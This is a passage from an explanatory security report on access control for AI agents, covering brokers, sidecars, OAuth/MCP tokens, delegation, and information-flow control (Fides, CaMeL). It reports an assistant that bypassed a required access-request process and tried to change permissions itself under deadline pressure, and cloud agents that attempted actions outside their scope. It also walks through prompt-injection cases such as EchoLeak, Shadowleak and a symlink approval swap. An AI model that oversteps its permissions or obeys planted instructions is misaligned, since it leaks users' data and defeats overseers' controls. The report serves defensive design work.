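It also has to be a decision about that object, which it wasn't for the invoice. Security researchers have known about both problems for decades. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) argues that they are worse with coding agents, because these agents read projects that strangers can write to, and the agents themselves can be led to create misleading links. In one case from 2026, six coding assistants wrote to a project file that was really a link to a file in the user's home folder. Their approval windows showed the link's name, so the user approved a change to one file and the assistant changed another.

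Commey's prototype, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), runs the agent in a sandbox where it can't open even its own project files. The agent has to send each request to a separate program, the broker. The broker follows any links to the actual file, records the file system's ID number for it, and applies the policy to the file's real location. To read the file, the broker goes through the folders one at a time, refuses any links, and checks that the file it reaches has the same ID number as the one it approved. In the shop example, a broker like this would have based its decision on the invoice.

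Human approvals need the same treatment. In an early version of ZTAC, an agent could ask to read `cert.txt`, a link to a harmless test certificate. Once the reviewer approved the request, the agent could point the link at a password file and use the same approval to read it. ZTAC now ties each approval to the actual file as well as the request. Each approval can be used only once and expires after ten minutes.

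Commey tested five set-ups with 74 scripted attacks, 46 single operations and seven longer pieces of ordinary work on a small Python project.

| Defence | Successful attacks (of 74) | Operations completed (of 46) | Longer tasks completed (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 46 | 7 |
| List of allowed tools | 66 | 46 | 7 |
| The same list, with a sandbox around commands | 56 | 46 | 7 |
| ZTAC's broker without the agent's sandbox | 12 | 43 | 4 |
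| Full ZTAC | 2 | 43 | 4 |

Full ZTAC held another 14 attacks for human review. The two attacks that succeeded sent a disguised access key to a site that the policy allowed. Without the sandbox around the agent, ZTAC stopped none of the ten attacks in which the agent bypassed the broker.

Commey designed both the defence and the attacks, and tested with scripts instead of a real agent, so outsiders could well find more gaps. While building the tests, he found eight flaws in his own system, seven of which were confusions between names and objects. Full ZTAC also failed at a routine software development task, a build that starts other programs, because it doesn't let the programs it runs start new ones.

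The same idea applies beyond files. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) ties authorisation for a change to a support ticket to the ticket's number and version, the operation, and a hash of the content. If a colleague edits the ticket in the meantime, the approval no longer matches. Requiring everything to match exactly would also block harmless changes. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) therefore requires an exact match for the action, but not for internal identifiers that a system may regenerate without changing anyone's authority.

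### Browser requests and sidecars

The gap between an agent's actions and their effects is even wider when the agent uses a web browser. It clicks on a position on the screen, and the same click could open an email or delete one. In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) tried forbidding a browser agent to open Hacker News directly. The agent got there by searching for the site and clicking on the result.

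Meng and colleagues' system, ceLLMate, checks the HTTP requests that the browser sends to websites, regardless of which clicks produced them. For example, a request to add a security key to a user's GitLab account has a recognisable address and form. The researchers want each website to publish an "agent sitemap" that links its requests to actions such as placing an order, so that a policy can, for instance, allow a purchase only below a certain price.

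In tests, ceLLMate blocked prompt injection attacks from the WASP benchmark and increased latency by 7.25 to 15%. Language models chose and filled in the right policies for a user's task more than 94% of the time. The approach depends on websites publishing accurate sitemaps. ceLLMate also doesn't track where the data in a request came from, so it can't stop an agent from putting a secret into a comment it is allowed to post.

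*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a broader check. It pairs each agent with a sidecar, a separate program that intercepts everything the agent sends out, including tool calls, file access and messages to other agents. The sidecar covers one agent across every service it uses, unlike a gateway, which protects the service behind it from every agent that connects through it.

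The sidecar can allow a request, refuse it, ask the user, or remove part of the content. In the shop, it might pass a customer's address to the courier and remove the order history. It applies fixed rules to clear-cut requests and sends those that depend on context to a slower check, which may use a language model. The rules come from a central system that the agents can't reach. Tran and colleagues offer this as a reference design and have not tested it. The slower check would bring back some of the unreliability that fixed rules avoid.

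### The case for layers, and what they cost

Commey's experiments give some evidence that layers help. ZTAC protects git, which tracks versions of code, by filtering the options an agent can give it and running it in a sandbox. Removing the filter let one more attack succeed, removing the sandbox let two, and removing both let five, so two of the five succeeded only when both layers were removed. Layers work best when they rely on different information. The first four checks in the shop added little protection for the invoice because they all relied on the same path.

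Automatic checks usually add little delay compared with the time a model takes to respond. A request through ZTAC's broker takes about 4 milliseconds, most of it spent saving a record that prevents anyone from repeating an old request. But the broker handles one request at a time, up to about 300 file reads per second, so a company with many agents would need several brokers. Human approval is much slower, and the 46 ordinary operations needed eight approvals. Commey did not study how carefully a tired reviewer would read them.

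Inconsistent rules are a more serious problem. Each layer has its own notation, so somebody has to write the same policy in each one. ZTAC reduces the risk by generating the sandbox's rules from the broker's. The two behaved as specified in all 52 cases that Commey compared, but he had earlier found a case in which they disagreed. The broker sent requests to read a file with two names to a reviewer, while the sandbox checked only names, so a program could read a protected file under its other name without approval.

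Where two layers can't match exactly, it is safer to make one of them stricter. Zhou and Zhang point out that a control that blocks some permitted operations prevents some useful work but stays within the policy. A company still has to monitor how much work it loses, or its staff will start asking for exceptions.

Each layer also adds code that the company has to trust. ZTAC has 3,164 lines of it, not counting its libraries and the operating system's sandbox. AgentBound relies on Docker and several parts of the Linux kernel, and a flaw in Docker could let a malicious server escape its container. Sandboxes can fail, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. A company may get more protection from two well-maintained checks, one that takes the task into account and one at the resource, than from six that it has no time to review.

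### Making sure that requests reach a check

None of these systems can check a request that it never receives. A practical solution is to start from the asset, list every route by which an agent could reach it, and note which check covers each one. For the shop's invoices, the list would include the file tool, any tool that runs commands, the backup system and the file server's own web page. If a route has no check, the shop can add one or close the route.

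The agent also shouldn't hold credentials that work without the check. If the gateway keeps the file server's password and the file server accepts the agent's deletions only from the gateway, the server will refuse a script that calls it directly. Commey recommends this even for the key that an agent uses to reach its own model. The broker could add that key to each request so that the agent never has it.

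AgentBound downloads and installs a server's package before it turns on the firewall, so the network rules don't cover code that runs during installation. A company could close this gap by installing packages in a separate environment with its own restrictions.

A check can also stop too early, because a coding agent may leave a file in a project that a developer's editor later runs outside the agent's sandbox. All eight attacks of this kind in Commey's tests succeeded against the sandbox around commands. ZTAC has a list of files that other programs are known to run. It blocks the agent from writing them or requires a person's approval first, but someone has to keep the list up to date. The agent may have good reason to change an ordinary test or build script, so a developer has to read the change before running the script.

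## A cloud deployment: acting for a person and passing permission on

Access checks depend on reliable information about who is making a request and on whose behalf, wherever a company puts them. Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*, describe how a large cloud provider supplies that information for the agents that help run its network. They don't name the provider, but all six work for Microsoft and the system uses Microsoft's identity software. More than 20 agents there use over 30 tools and services across hundreds of data centres. One wrongly configured network device can set off an outage that affects millions of people.

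### A joint identity for the person and the agent

The provider's agents never act on their own authority. Each request carries a token from the person who gave the agent the job, the agent's own identity, and details of the job, such as the incident that prompted it and any time limit. The agent can do only what all three allow:

allowed = P(person) ∩ P(agent) ∩ P(job).

Suppose an engineer may read and change devices in data centres 1 and 2, the agent may read devices anywhere, and the incident concerns data centre 2. The agent can then read devices in data centre 2 but do nothing else. The engineer can't use it to read devices in data centre 3, and a planted instruction can't make it change a device. The log records both identities, so an investigator can tell the agent's requests from those the engineer made personally.

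The person must have an active session for this to work. Malik and colleagues list that as a limitation, because incidents also happen at night. The provider could accept older tokens, but then a token would no longer show that anyone was around to supervise the agent.

### One write request at five layers

The decision point first confirms that the person's token is fresh and the agent's identity is valid, then checks the request at five layers. The table shows how rules based on the paper's examples apply to an invented request. In this request, an agent has traced a fault to a setting on a switch, so it calls `Topology-UpdateConfig` for that switch and gives the environment as `prod-west`.

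| Layer | What the decision point checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Membership of the required security group | Pass |
| Tool | Whether the agent may use the topology service | Pass |
| Function | Whether the agent may call `Topology-UpdateConfig` | Refuse, because its role covers only reading |
| Parameter | Whether a value matches a forbidden pattern | Refuse, because even the role for writing excludes `prod-.*` |
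| Execution context | Whether an incident is active and the job covers at most ten devices | Pass |

A refusal at any layer blocks the request. The agent receives the most specific reason for the refusal, which helps with debugging, but no information about the rest of the permissions.

If somebody mistakenly gave the agent the write role, the pattern would still stop this call. But it would not stop a call for an environment named `production-west`, which doesn't contain `prod-`. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about lists of forbidden things applies here. Another sample policy in the paper avoids this problem by listing the data centres a role may query.

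Under a broader rule that always applies, agents may write to telemetry and to office and development systems, but not to core platform services or network devices. To change a device, an agent has to hand the job to a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that people have written, reviewed and tested. The playbook runs under its own system identity and can hold write permissions that no agent can get.

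Riskier operations need more approval. Reading requires only a standing role. A configuration change requires temporary extra permission, which lasts at most eight hours and which an agent can use only through a playbook. A write to production requires several people to approve that single operation, and an agent can't start the approval process. In the example, the engineer would have to start it. Malik and colleagues call the scheme progressive trust escalation, but an agent doesn't earn wider permissions by working well for a long time.

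Playbooks limit the agent to a set of tested actions, but it may still choose the wrong playbook, or the right one for the wrong switch. A playbook also has permissions that the agent lacks, so it could become a confused deputy unless it checks what the engineer is allowed to do. Malik and colleagues don't describe such a check.

### Rules written by the team that runs the tool

Each tool's policy is a text file owned by the team that runs the tool. Changes to it must be reviewed, and they take effect less than 30 seconds after approval, without a restart. A central team managed the policies for the first three months. After the tool teams took over, the median time for a policy change fell from 5.3 days to 0.8, conflicts between policies fell from 8.2 to 1.4 a month, and new teams joined three times as fast.

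These results compare one organisation before and after, so practice may account for part of the improvement. Faster changes also let a faulty rule reach production sooner. The platform validates the format of every policy and sets some limits that teams can't override, but within those limits it relies on their judgement. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that people who know a tool well may not have the security expertise to write its policy.

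### What eight months without an unauthorized write can show

The system had no unauthorized write operations in eight months of production use. Access decisions took 3.2 milliseconds on average, and 99% took no more than 8.1 milliseconds. The system detected 47 attempts to exceed permissions and blocked them all. It also wrongly blocked 0.3% of legitimate operations.

Malik and colleagues don't define "unauthorized". It could mean a write that the policy forbids, in which case the zero shows that the decision point enforced its own rules on the requests that reached it. It could also mean a write that no responsible person would have approved. To count those, someone would have to review the writes that the policy allowed, including the ones that playbooks made at an agent's suggestion, and the paper doesn't mention any such review.

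The 47 attempts raise a similar problem. If the same component detects and blocks attempts, an attempt that gets around it appears in neither count. The paper reports how often the system refused legitimate operations but not how often it allowed bad ones. It also reports no check by anyone outside the company.

There was also no comparison group. The provider didn't run the same agents with simpler controls, so nobody can say what the five layers added. The ban on agents writing to core services and devices could have produced most of the result without the other rules. Nor is eight months very long for a rare event. If unauthorized writes happened at random, once every eight months on average, the chance of seeing none in a given eight months would be

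e⁻¹ ≈ 37%.

The paper doesn't report how many of the agents' roughly 450 daily operations were writes, though that number would be useful. Playbooks ran 1,474 times during a "measurement period" of unstated length.

The report is better evidence that a large organisation can run such checks on live agents without much delay. It also shows that the checks were needed, since agents regularly tried to use tools outside their scope, including abilities they had hallucinated. Most refusals came at the parameter layer, so agents often chose a permitted function but asked for too much with it. Refusals became rarer over time. Malik and colleagues think the agents learned their boundaries, but the teams were rewriting the policies during the same months, which could also have reduced refusals.

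### Putting both identities into a credential

The easiest way to let an agent act for someone is to give it that person's password or a shared administrator account. But NIST says sharing a credential undermines accountability, because the service can no longer verify who is carrying out a transaction.

In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who has built several AI products for companies, describes a test of his team's assistant, which was supposed to file requests for access. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permissions directly. An agent with an administrator's account would have succeeded, and the log would have shown only that account.

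Most online services already support OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access to an account without the password. The user approves the access at an authorization server, which issues a token, and the program shows the token to the service. Vuppala points to two extensions that suit agents. OAuth Token Exchange lets the agent act for the user under its own name, with both identities on record. With Rich Authorization Requests, the agent can ask for one action on one resource instead of a broad permission. In simplified notation, a credential that used both might contain:

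```
user:       clerk 12
agent:      support-agent
action:     send summary 88
recipient:  alice@partner.example
expires:    17:00
```

The organisation decides what the clerk may hand over, as neither extension specifies this. The service that receives the credential has to enforce every limit the organisation sets.

Vuppala's own design can limit such a credential to one action on one resource. An employee, Emily, asks for permission to view a dashboard. The system confirms the details with her and records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the one permitted action, submitting a single request. If the agent tries to grant the access itself, the application refuses. Emily's sign-in proves who asked, and her confirmation proves that she agreed to the request, but neither gives the agent an administrator's authority. After someone approves the request, a separate service grants the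 access. It takes the details from the stored record instead of from the agent, and checks again that Emily is eligible.

Asking the user to confirm a request doesn't help if the agent can press the button itself. For riskier requests, Vuppala recommends requiring something the agent can't produce, such as a tap on a physical key or a biometric check.

### What an MCP token covers

Agents that use Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers get a simpler kind of token. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced the protocol's current version on 28 July, and the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out how an agent gets the token. The agent's software first sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and replies with the scope it requires, a short label such as `files:read`. The software then opens the authorization server's page in a browser, the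 user approves, and the software receives a token to include in every later request.

The token is valid at only one server. The software must name that server when it requests the token, and the server must reject any token issued for a different one. If the server needs to call another service, it must get a separate token and must not forward the one it received. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) explains that these rules prevent anyone from misusing a token across services. The rules depend partly on the authorization server, which may not support tokens for a named recipient.

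The Agentic AI Foundation notes that the July version also requires the agent's software to verify which authorization server sent a reply, whenever the reply identifies one. Without this check, an attacker who controls one authorization server could get the software to hand over an authorization code issued by another.

Authorization remains optional in MCP. Servers that run on the user's own computer and exchange data directly with the agent should take their credentials from that computer instead of using MCP's authorization process. The protocol's list of supporting standards includes neither token exchange nor rich authorization requests. Zhou and Zhang describe its scopes as coarse. For example, a label such as `mail.send` cannot include Alice's name.

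Scopes also tend to accumulate. When a token doesn't cover an operation, the server names the scopes it needs, and the agent's software works out its next request as

S(new) = S(old) ∪ S(needed).

Keeping the old scopes prevents the agent from losing permissions it still needs, but after a long task it may hold every permission that any step required. Progent would require approval for each increase, whereas MCP lets the authorization server decide whether to involve the user. Short-lived tokens would limit the build-up, and MCP recommends but doesn't require them.

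### Passing permission to another agent

An agent may hand part of its work to a second agent, which then needs its own permission. According to Zhou and Zhang, SAGA, a security architecture for multi-agent systems, separates permission to contact an agent from authorisation for the requests that follow, which a single token could easily merge. For example, the online shop's agent could be allowed to ask a courier's agent where a parcel is without being allowed to redirect it. SAGA also checks that tokens are still valid and limits requests.

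CAPMAS, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, uses tokens that a holder can restrict further before passing them on. An agent with permission to buy stationery for up to €100 could give a second agent permission to buy paper for up to €40. Cryptography prevents the second agent from removing the new limits, but it can't correct an initial permission that was too broad. The initial permission may be too broad because the system chooses its scope by comparing the scope's meaning with the task.

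Malik and colleagues concede that their deployment doesn't fully handle chains of agents. Their policies apply to one agent at a time, so an agent may act on another's output with no rule for how far to trust it.

### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST has not yet issued a finished standard or guide for agent identity. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft that consisted largely of questions. They asked how an agent should prove its authority for a particular action, how to handle delegation, and how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do. The standards they were considering included OAuth, MCP and an attribute-based system with built-in delegation.

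The project begins with agents inside companies, where the owner can control both the agent and the systems it uses. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources out of this first phase. This phase will therefore give little direct help to an organisation like Services Australia, whose portal was entered by somebody else's agent.

According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, NIST warned in a post of 27 August against long-lived keys, and against relying on human approval when agents ask so often that people agree by reflex. It suggested approving a range of actions in advance and stopping the agent if it leaves that range. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalized its general guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse.

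*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles on 27 October, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, the record of its actions should be out of its reach, and the rules on what it may do should be separate from its decisions about what to try. The cloud deployment already follows much of this. NIST accepts that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle, and a practical guide with worked examples is still to come.

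### One summary to Alice, or any mail to anyone

In Zhou and Zhang's mail example, the approved policy allows a single effect, sending summary S to Alice:

⟦P⟧ = {send(S, Alice)}.

The system then issues a credential that lets the agent send mail. If the agent can read 200 documents and knows 50 addresses, the credential allows 10,000 combinations of one document and one recipient. The user approved only one, so allowing the other 9,999 violates Zhou and Zhang's condition that the controls may allow nothing outside the policy, α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧.

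The company has to restore the missing limits. It can use a detailed credential like the one shown earlier if the mail service supports it and checks the recipient and the content. Many services support only the broad permission. For those, the company can give the broad credential to a separate program that sits between the agent and the mail service and sends only what matches the user's approval. In SUDP, another system in the survey, a custodian similarly holds the credentials and carries out the approved operation itself.

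The condition can also test the cloud deployment's sample policy. If its owners meant to exclude all production environments, the pattern `prod-.*` fails if someone names an environment `production-west`, because the pattern doesn't match that name.

### Two agents and one purchase

Restricting tokens as they pass from agent to agent doesn't prevent the duplicate purchase in Zhou and Zhang's example, where the user authorises buying one item and agents A and B each have permission to buy it. Neither token allows more than the original, but together they allow two purchases.

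When a policy limits a total, the condition has to compare whole histories instead of single actions. The user's policy allows three histories: no purchase, a purchase by A, or a purchase by B. The two tokens also allow A and B to buy one after the other, which the policy does not allow.

The table shows why a shared count of remaining purchases needs an indivisible reservation.

| Step | Check first, update later | One indivisible reservation |
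|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reads that one purchase remains | A reserves the purchase, and none remains |
| 2 | B reads that one purchase remains | B tries to reserve and gets a refusal |
| 3 | A buys and sets the count to zero | A buys |
| 4 | B buys and sets the count to zero | B reports that it can't buy |
| Items bought | 2 | 1 |

The same method works for money or any other quantity. Let L be the limit, u the amount already used and r the amount that agents have reserved but not yet used. The system accepts a new reservation of size q only if

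u + r + q ≤ L,

and adds q to r in the same step. If two agents share a budget of €500 and the first reserves €300, a request for €250 from the second fails even though nobody has spent anything yet.

Many systems set limits for each agent separately. The cloud deployment has quotas for each agent and each tool, which stop one agent from running out of control but don't cap what several agents do together. Malik and colleagues don't explain whether agents working on the same incident share the ten-device limit.

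### Requests that nobody can call back

The reservation doesn't settle what to do if A sends its order and gets no reply. The order may have been lost, the seller may still be processing it, or the purchase may have gone through and only the reply was lost. If the system releases the reservation, B can buy a second item. If it keeps the reservation and the order never arrived, the user gets nothing. Zhou and Zhang recommend treating the item as possibly bought until the seller confirms what happened, so it stays in r in the formula.

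How quickly the system can resolve the doubt depends on the seller. Some services can report whether a request went through, some can cancel it, and some can recognise a repeat. If Vuppala's request system saves a request but the reply gets lost, an identical retry returns the original tracking number without creating a second request. This doesn't work if the agent rewords its order, so it is safer to have ordinary software assign a number at the reservation and require that number for every purchase. The agent can then word the order however it likes, as long as it has no other way to buy.

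A user who changes their mind faces the same uncertainty. What revocation achieves depends on how far the request has got.

| When the user revokes permission | Effect of the revocation | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent sends the order | Blocks the order | Nothing |
| After it sends the order, with no reply yet | Blocks a retry | The purchase may have gone through |
| After the purchase | Blocks further purchases | The user needs a refund |
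| After the agent has sent someone a document | Blocks further messages | The recipient keeps the document |

Revoking a permission also has to invalidate every copy of it. A service that checks only a token's signature and expiry time will accept a revoked token until it expires, which is a good reason to keep tokens short-lived. When a user withdraws a permission, MiniScope, a system that holds users' credentials on an agent's behalf, cancels the session tokens that depend on it.

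Delegation complicates this further, because two agents may pass work to the same third agent. VERA, which Zhou and Zhang also describe, revokes one link in the delegation chain at a time, so the third agent remains available as long as another valid path leads to it. Revoking all of its permissions would interrupt work that another agent legitimately gave it.

Stopping at once may sometimes be worse than letting the work finish. If an engineer at the cloud provider withdrew approval while a playbook was changing ten switches, four might have the new setting and six the old one. The playbook would then need a tested way to undo the four changes or complete the other six, and permission to do so after the engineer had withdrawn the original approval.

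## EchoLeak: when permitted access still leaks data

In 2025, researchers showed that an outsider could use a flaw known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) to extract confidential data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. The attack worked even though Copilot read only what it had permission to read. Revoking an agent's permission after such a leak doesn't recover the data.

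*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from a report by Aim Security, the security company that discovered it. Copilot can read the emails and files that its user can read. The attacker had no account at the user's company and couldn't question Copilot, but could email an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot about a work matter, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed the email's instructions. Its answer included a web address containing confidential data. The employee's software automatically contacted that address while displaying the answer, which sent the data to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

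Aim Security reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and published an advisory on 11 June. EchoLeak shows that such a leak was possible in a widely used product, though Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

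Other flaws of this type have been found. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists another way to make Copilot disclose information, also scored 9.3, and STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) lists one scored 7.1. Neither entry reports exploitation. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also describes Shadowleak, a demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that OpenAI fixed in August 2025. An email led the agent to search the user's inbox and visit a web address containing the results. The request came from the service's own computers, so a company monitoring its employees' machines might have found no trace of it.

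### Why checking each read was not enough

Suppose that a decision point had examined every step of EchoLeak separately.

| Step | What the check finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot reads the outsider's email | It is in the employee's own mailbox | Allow |
| Copilot reads an internal file | The employee may read this file | Allow |
| Copilot answers the employee | The employee may read everything in the answer | Allow |
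| The employee's software contacts the address in the answer | The address contains text from the file and belongs to an outsider | Deny, if the check can recognise the text |

The first three decisions are correct. Narrower read permissions would have limited the damage, since Copilot can only leak files it can open. But an employee who asks about a confidential project needs Copilot to open that project's files, and those are the ones an attacker wants.

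The last step needs a separate permission. Zhou and Zhang point out that access to a document need not include authority to transmit it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly warns companies that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised. In EchoLeak, the last step is hard to check because the check depends on where the text in the address came from, and a web request doesn't contain that information.

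### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Copilot had private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The AWS and SANS specialists advise companies not to combine all three in one agent. The programmer Simon Willison had earlier named this combination the "lethal trifecta".

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until prompt injection can be reliably detected, an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session: it processes untrustworthy input, has access to sensitive systems or private data, and makes changes or communicates externally. The third property is wider than Willison's, so the rule also covers an agent that deletes files without sending anything out. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Meta illustrates the rule with an agent that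 manages someone's email.

| Restricted property | How the email agent could work | What its user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads mail only from trusted senders | Help with mail from strangers |
| Private data | It runs in a test environment without real mail | Answers based on the user's own mail |
| Outside effects | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | Time spent on checking or on keeping a list |

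A designer can apply the rule before writing any code. An agent may also switch from one pair of properties to another during a session. Meta suggests that an agent could first search the internet, then irreversibly switch to reading internal systems with outside communication disabled.

Meta doesn't claim the rule prevents agent mistakes, excessive permissions or minor effects of an injection, such as a false statement in an answer. A user may also approve a draft without reading it. The first row of the table is also weak because a trusted colleague can forward a stranger's message.

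The rule is coarse because it applies to the whole agent. Once an agent that holds private data has read one stranger's email, it may write only to trusted recipients unless a person checks the message. This applies even when the agent is only sending a new customer the public price list. After EchoLeak, Microsoft reportedly added options to keep external messages out of Copilot in certain contexts, but Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot may then miss relevant information. A finer rule would have to distinguish between pieces of data.

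### Labels and how they combine

Information-flow control does this by attaching restrictions to data and enforcing them wherever the data goes after an agent has read it. FORGE's marks for tainted and secret events were a simple version. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents a fuller one from Microsoft called Fides, which labels every value with whether it is trusted and which people may read it.

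When a program computes a value z from x and y, the label of z is the join of their labels:

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y).

The join is the least restrictive label that respects both. For trust, this means that z is trusted only if x and y both are. For confidentiality, only people who may read both inputs may read the result:

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

Like FORGE, Fides treats a language model's output as if it depended on everything the model received, so the output's label is the join of all the input labels. For example, if Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of the two.

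Before a tool runs, a policy compares the labels with what the call would do. Two policies cover most cases. The *trusted action* policy requires that no untrusted data influenced the decision to make the call or the choice of important arguments, such as the recipient. The *permitted flow* policy applies to calls that send data d to a set of recipients R, and requires

R ⊆ readers(d).

### A courier's rate and a stranger's address

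Suppose the shop's clerk asks the agent to answer the courier's latest question and include the rate from the contract. Only the clerk and the manager may read the rate. The latest message in the mailbox they share comes from a stranger who is posing as the courier. The agent's plan is a short program:

```
rate    = read_contract("courier").rate
mail    = read_latest_email("courier")
address = extract("reply address", mail)
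body    = write_answer(rate, mail.question)
send_email(to = address, body = body)
```

| Value | Trusted | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `rate` | Yes | Clerk, manager |
| `mail` | No | Clerk, manager, stranger |
| `address` | No | Clerk, manager, stranger |
| `body` | No | Clerk, manager |

The body is untrusted because the stranger's question went into it, and the stranger may not read it because the rate went into it too. The call on the program's last line therefore fails the permitted flow policy. It also fails the trusted action policy because the recipient's address is untrusted, so the email doesn't go out. Nobody had to recognise the message as a fraud, and the result would be the same if it had really come from the courier.

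Other recipients would pass one policy and fail the other.

| Recipient | Trusted action | Permitted flow | If one policy is enough | If both must pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stranger, with the address from the email | Fail | Fail | Block | Block |
| The courier, with the address from the shop's own directory | Pass | Fail | Allow | Block |
| The manager, with the address from the email | Fail | Pass | Allow | Block |

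If the shop allows any message that satisfies either policy, the clerk can deliberately send confidential data to an outsider, provided that no untrusted text chose the outsider. A stranger can also cause a message to be sent to the manager, which may be a nuisance but leaks nothing. Requiring both policies is safer, but then the clerk can't answer the real courier until somebody adds the courier to the people who may read the rate.

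The same labels would have identified the problem in EchoLeak. Copilot's answer contained internal data and came from a context that included an outsider's email, so a request that sent part of that answer to an outside address would have failed both policies. But Costa and colleagues treat an answer to the user as harmless and normally check only tool calls, and EchoLeak's data left while the user's software was displaying an answer. They note that a developer can also apply the policies to answers, which would have been essential for Copilot.

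### Planning without reading untrusted text

In the example, the agent made its plan before it opened the email. If the planning model had read the email first, all its later decisions would have been untrusted, and the trusted action policy would have blocked almost all further work. In 2023, Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern to avoid this problem. One model plans and calls tools but never receives untrusted text, while a second, quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. The first model uses a name such as `mail` to pass the text along without reading it.

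CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented at a conference on secure machine learning in 2026, builds on this idea. The planning model writes a program from the user's request. An interpreter then runs the program, tracks which values depend on which others, and checks the policies at each tool call. An email can supply a value to the program but can't add a line to it. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain a drawback in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, which is that the plan can't depend on anything the agent learns while carrying it out.

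Fides is more flexible. It plans one step at a time and replaces a tool's result with a name only if the result's label is stricter than the conversation's current label. The planning model can use the quarantined model to summarise or extract something, and that answer is also returned under a name. The planning model can also open the hidden text, but the conversation then takes on the text's label and later tool calls may fail.

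Some questions need only a yes or no from the quarantined model, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. Fides records that the answer can hold only one bit, and a policy may accept it even though it comes from untrusted text. One bit is too small to carry a planted instruction, but the answer can still be wrong. Quarantine also doesn't protect the summary, since an email can contain an instruction that makes the quarantined model return an empty one.

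### Fides against an undefended agent

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. After reviewing the results by hand, they counted 152 successful attacks on the undefended agent. A defence that selects the necessary tools in advance let 20 succeed. Fides let none succeed with its policy checks on, but 21 with them off, because nothing then stopped the planning model from opening hidden text and acting on it.

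All attacks on the ordinary agent also failed once it had labels and policy checks, even with no text hidden. So the checks provide the security, and hiding the text lets the agent complete some tasks that the checks would otherwise block. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there were no attacks.

| Environment | Undefended agent | Same agent with policy checks | Fides with policy checks |
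|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The paper's headline result, that Fides completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, compares it with a basic agent that has policy checks. If each environment counts equally, Fides completes an average of 50% of tasks, that agent 42% and the undefended one 84%. A company that adopted Fides with this model would lose about two fifths of the tasks its agent used to finish. Hiding text helped in every environment except travel, because many travel tools are allowed to run on untrusted data anyway and GPT-4o often handled the hidden values badly. With o1, a model trained to reason at length, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

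AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successful attacks against Fides, and the total fell to zero only after the researchers reviewed and rejected them. Across all the defences, they rejected attempts that the policy had blocked, messages that the policy allowed, and attacks that changed the wording of a text without changing the agent's actions. Attacks of the last kind could still harm someone who relied on the altered text.

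The test also used unusually favourable labels. AgentDojo doesn't label fields as trusted or untrusted, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. No attack could therefore arrive through a field wrongly marked as trusted. The experiment is good evidence that the enforcement works when the labels are right.

### Wrong labels and necessary exceptions

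In a company, the labels will sometimes be wrong. Fides infers who may read an email from its sender and recipients, though one of them may have shared it more widely. If the shop treats everything in its contracts folder as trusted and the clerk saves a stranger's attachment there, the stranger's text becomes trusted too. Zhou and Zhang note that Fides depends on code around each tool to assign labels or pass them on. An error in that code makes every later check unreliable, even if the check itself works correctly. Fides also treats tool descriptions as trusted, so it doesn't defend against an attacker who can write one.

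Labels only get stricter as values combine, so a useful system needs exceptions. *Declassification* releases restricted data, as when the shop tells a courier its rate. *Endorsement* lets untrusted data influence a protected decision, as when the clerk confirms that an email really came from the courier. Costa and colleagues suggest that a company might mark a document as trusted after a program has scanned it for planted instructions. They warn that relying on this scan can weaken the guarantee, because an attacker then only has to get past the scanner.

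### Tasks that depend on what the text says

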